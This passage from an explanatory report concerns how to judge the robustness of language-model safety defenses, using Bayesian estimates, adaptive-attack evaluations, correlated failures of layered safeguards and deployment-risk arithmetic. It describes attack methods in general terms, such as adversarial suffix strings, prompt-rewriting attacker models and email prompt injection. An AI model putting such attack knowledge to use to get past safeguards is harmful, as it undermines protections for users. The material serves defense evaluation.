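The re-tests in the table also mix two kinds of result. Some contradict the original claims, while others used a harder attack than the original authors had considered. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) make this distinction in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which tested seven safeguards on a small chatbot from 2023. One safeguard, a filter that blocks text to which the chatbot's own model assigns a low probability, blocked every prompt that ended in a machine-generated string of odd characters and words, but none of 100 prompts made of ordinary sentences.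 Researchers had originally tested several of the seven safeguards against such strings, so Alotaibi and Ahmed call their findings "not a correction of the original papers".

A forecaster has to decide whether to predict that a defense will fail a harder test or that its paper overstates what it does. The filter would almost certainly fail against an attacker who writes fluently, but a claim that it stops those strings would still be true. Overstatement is therefore less common than failure on harder tests.

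### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a defense is strong after it passes a test. Let π be the probability before the test, s the share of strong defenses that pass, and w the share of weak defenses that pass. Then

P(strong | pass) = πs / [πs + (1 − π)w]

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of proposed defenses are strong, and that a strong defense passes any test 95% of the time and fails the other 5% because of bugs or bad luck. If weak defenses pass their authors' test 60% of the time, then out of 1,000 proposed defenses, 95 strong ones and 540 weak ones will pass. A defense that passes therefore has a 15% chance (95/635) of being strong.

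Suppose 100 of 1,000 defenses are strong, and 95 of the strong ones pass testing. If authors keep revising until 90% of the weak defenses also pass, the probability that a passing defense is strong is 95/905, or 10.5%, barely above the 10% before testing. If a hard adaptive test lets only 5% of the weak defenses through, 95 strong and 45 weak defenses pass, and the probability is 68%.

The next table shows how these results change with the starting probability.

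| Weak defenses that pass | Start at 2% | Start at 10% | Start at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 10.5% | 31% |
| 60% | 3% | 15% | 40% |
| 5% | 28% | 68% | 89% |

The share of weak defenses that pass matters most. Lowering it from 90% to 5% multiplies the odds that a defense is strong by 18, while raising the starting probability from 10% to 30% multiplies them by about four. The pass rate for strong defenses hardly matters. If it were 80% instead of 95%, the 68% would fall only to 64%. So a reader should spend most of their time working out how easily a weak defense could have got the same result.

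A forecaster can easily count the authors' test twice. The 10% applies to all proposed defenses, including those that their authors abandoned. But re-tests of published defenses cover defenses that already passed their authors' tests, so a forecaster who starts from those results shouldn't raise the estimate because a new defense passed too.

Two tests also provide less evidence than the formula implies if they tend to miss the same weak defenses. If the tests missed weak defenses independently, and 5% of weak defenses passed the hard test, a defense that passed both tests would have a 77% probability of being strong. But weaknesses that the authors' test missed may be unusually hard to detect. If 10% of the weak defenses that passed the authors' test also pass the hard test, the probability falls to 63%.

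Most readers want an attack success rate (ASR) rather than the probability that a defense is strong. Suppose the reported ASR is 2%, and the real rate would be about 5% for a strong defense and 80% for a weak one. If the defense has a 15% chance of being strong, the expected rate is 0.15 × 5 + 0.85 × 80, or about 69%. If the chance is 68%, the expected rate is 29%. The real rate is probably near 5% or near 80%, not near either average, so a forecaster should give both possibilities with their probabilities.

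A standard discount such as "add 20 points" would nearly always be wrong. In Croce and Hein's survey, most gaps were under five points and a few were over thirty.

### Features that should change the estimate

A test with an adaptive attack deserves more trust because it catches defenses that only recognize familiar attacks. It deserves even more if the authors tried attacks that work in different ways. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, and only a separate model that screened prompts and answers worked well. It cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3% when the attacker searched through combinations of fixed sentences. But the rate was 19% when an attacker model rewrote its own prompts, even though that attack had about a thirtieth of the search budget. Running the sentence search for longer might never have revealed this weakness.

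When a paper reports an attack's success rate at several budgets, a rate that is still rising at the largest budget would probably rise further with a larger one. A flat rate suggests that a larger budget would not help that attack, though a different attack could succeed more often.

Repeated runs matter because an attack that involves chance reaches different goals each time. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same search three times on the undefended chatbot, and the average correlation between two runs' results was only 0.62. With an ASR of 74% per run, two runs together would therefore reach about 81% of the goals. A paper that reports one run, or the average of several, leaves out the goals that only some runs reached.

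A failed attack by outsiders is stronger evidence that a defense works than a failed attack by its authors, provided the outsiders had the skill, time and access to succeed and were free to publish a successful attack.

A narrow claim needs a smaller discount because fewer attacks could disprove it. "Stops these 500 known jailbreaks" is probably true if the authors ran the test correctly. But a narrow claim is less useful, and the smaller discount applies only to what the claim covers. If a paper claims general robustness in its abstract and mentions the 500 jailbreaks only in its appendix, the general claim needs the full discount.

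Releasing code and weights lets critics attack the real system, so a year without a break is some evidence that a defense is strong. Suppose a defense starts with a 15% chance of being strong, and a weak defense with public code has a 50% chance of being publicly broken within a year. If nobody has broken the defense by then, the 15% rises to 26%. If the code is private and a weak defense has only a 5% chance of being publicly broken, the 15% rises to just under 16%. A year without a break also means little for an obscure defense with public code if nobody tried to break it.

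Details of the scoring can also show whether the authors looked for their own mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated judge that refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. Most of these were successful attacks (167 of the 240, according to a second judge), probably because safety-trained models tend to refuse to handle the most harmful text. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had scored every refusal to grade as a failed attack, the attack success rate for most of the safeguards would have been 7 to 9 points too low. A paper that reports how such responses were handled deserves more trust than one that doesn't mention them.

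These features tend to occur together, since a careful team will often include several of them. A reader who raises the odds separately for each one will end up too confident. It's safer to read the whole evaluation and then make a single estimate of how many weak defenses would have passed it.

### A forecast of robustness that somebody scored

At least one public forecasting contest has included a question about defenses. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started it in August 2021 on the platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score that any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark measured robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack, on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

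| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only benchmark where progress fell short of the forecast. The result was toward the low end of the range that forecasters had given a 90% chance. Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying, because it suggested that AI capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties advanced slowly.

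He also considered why the forecasts as a whole were poor. The prizes were small, averaging about $20 per participant for each question. The website limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions, and the participants may not have been skilled enough. He still thought progress in mathematics had been truly surprising, partly because other experienced forecasters had missed it too. None of these problems explains why only robustness fell short of its forecast.

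The RobustBench leaderboard's entry for 66.6% is a model published in March 2021, five months before the contest opened. The forecasters had expected a gain of almost four points in a year, but the record apparently didn't change.

One paper from late 2021 seemed to have made that gain. It added a new component to the record-holding model and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, slightly above the forecast. But images altered to fool the original model cut the new model's accuracy to 64.20%, lower than the original's. If the contest had accepted the AutoAttack score, the forecasters would have looked almost exactly right. Forecasting progress on defenses therefore also requires forecasting how well people will test them.

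A model presented in 2023 took the record past 70.4%. A year later, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the best robustness was still barely above 70%, compared with nearly 100% accuracy on unaltered images. Their model reached 73.71%, and in April 2026 it still had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard once every known attack was counted.

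Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scored the contest's next year, but only for the mathematics and exam benchmarks. The contest therefore has only one scored result for robustness, far too little to show whether forecasters are usually too optimistic about defenses. Some of his general lessons still apply. Experts who were offered a small reward for accurate numerical forecasts did better than he had expected from informal conversations with experts the year before. He also thinks most novices make their 95% ranges too narrow, and he reminds himself that a new system can be worse than an old one in some respects.

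A forecast about a defense needs an outcome that people can check, such as whether outsiders will publish an ASR above 50% within a year, using no more than 1,000 queries per goal and staying within the stated threat model. A forecaster can think a defense is probably weak and still give a published break a low probability, because someone has to attempt the break and publish it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance that outsiders could reach that ASR, a 30% chance that anyone will seriously try, and an 80% chance that a serious attempt on a breakable defense would succeed and be published. The probability of a published break is then 0.85 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 20%.

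### From attack success to deployment risk

A company can't estimate how much harm to expect from a high laboratory ASR alone, because the harm also depends on who attacks the system, what each attempt costs, whether anyone notices and what other protections are in place. The numbers in the next few paragraphs are again illustrative.

If 1,000 people want to misuse a system and 1% of them have the skill to carry out an attack that works 90% of the time, about nine will succeed. If someone then publishes a version that 20% of them can copy, about 180 will succeed, although the attack success rate is still 90%.

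Cost matters most when attackers want money. If each attempt costs $2 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $40 on average. That would stop someone who expects to make $10 from it. It wouldn't stop someone who expects to steal $10,000, even if a better defense cut the success rate to 1% and raised the average cost to $200.

Detection limits how many times someone can try. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker's account closed. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

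p / [p + (1 − p)d]

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the company catches 20% of failed attempts, an attacker has a 21% chance of succeeding before being caught. If the company catches only 1% of failed attempts, the chance rises to 84%. An attacker with ten separate accounts has a 90% chance even if the company catches 20%. Detection does not stop people who have downloaded the model's weights.

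Companies also combine several defenses, hoping that one will stop what another misses. Suppose two defenses see the same input, and attacks get past them with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the probability that an attack gets past both as

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. If each defense lets through 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 1% get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5%. If they always fail together, it is 10%, and the second defense adds nothing.

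People who recommend layering safeguards often multiply the rates as if ρ were zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed checked this by attacking whole combinations of safeguards. Wherever they had enough data to compare, more attacks succeeded than expected from the safeguards' separate results. The complete stack also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% expected from the separate results.

They couldn't attribute the shared failures to similarities between particular safeguards. Most of the correlation arose because some harmful requests were much easier to get answered than others. For comparison, they repeated the same attack on the undefended chatbot. No pair of safeguards clearly failed together more often than two of those runs succeeded together. So a company might replace one of its filters with a very different one and still find that the same requests get through.

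These results come from 100 harmful requests and two small chatbots from 2023, so readers can infer little from the exact rates about current commercial systems. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose the chatbot with less safety training as their main target because they needed attacks to succeed often enough to compare. Attacks rarely succeeded on the other chatbot, even without added safeguards.

The risk can be high even when the attack success rate (ASR) is low. If a planted instruction in an email works only 0.1% of the time and an attacker sends it to a million people whose assistants read their mail, about 1,000 assistants will follow it. The attacker loses almost nothing from the 999,000 failures. Very few people may attack a weapons filter, but a single success could do more harm than all of those emails combined.
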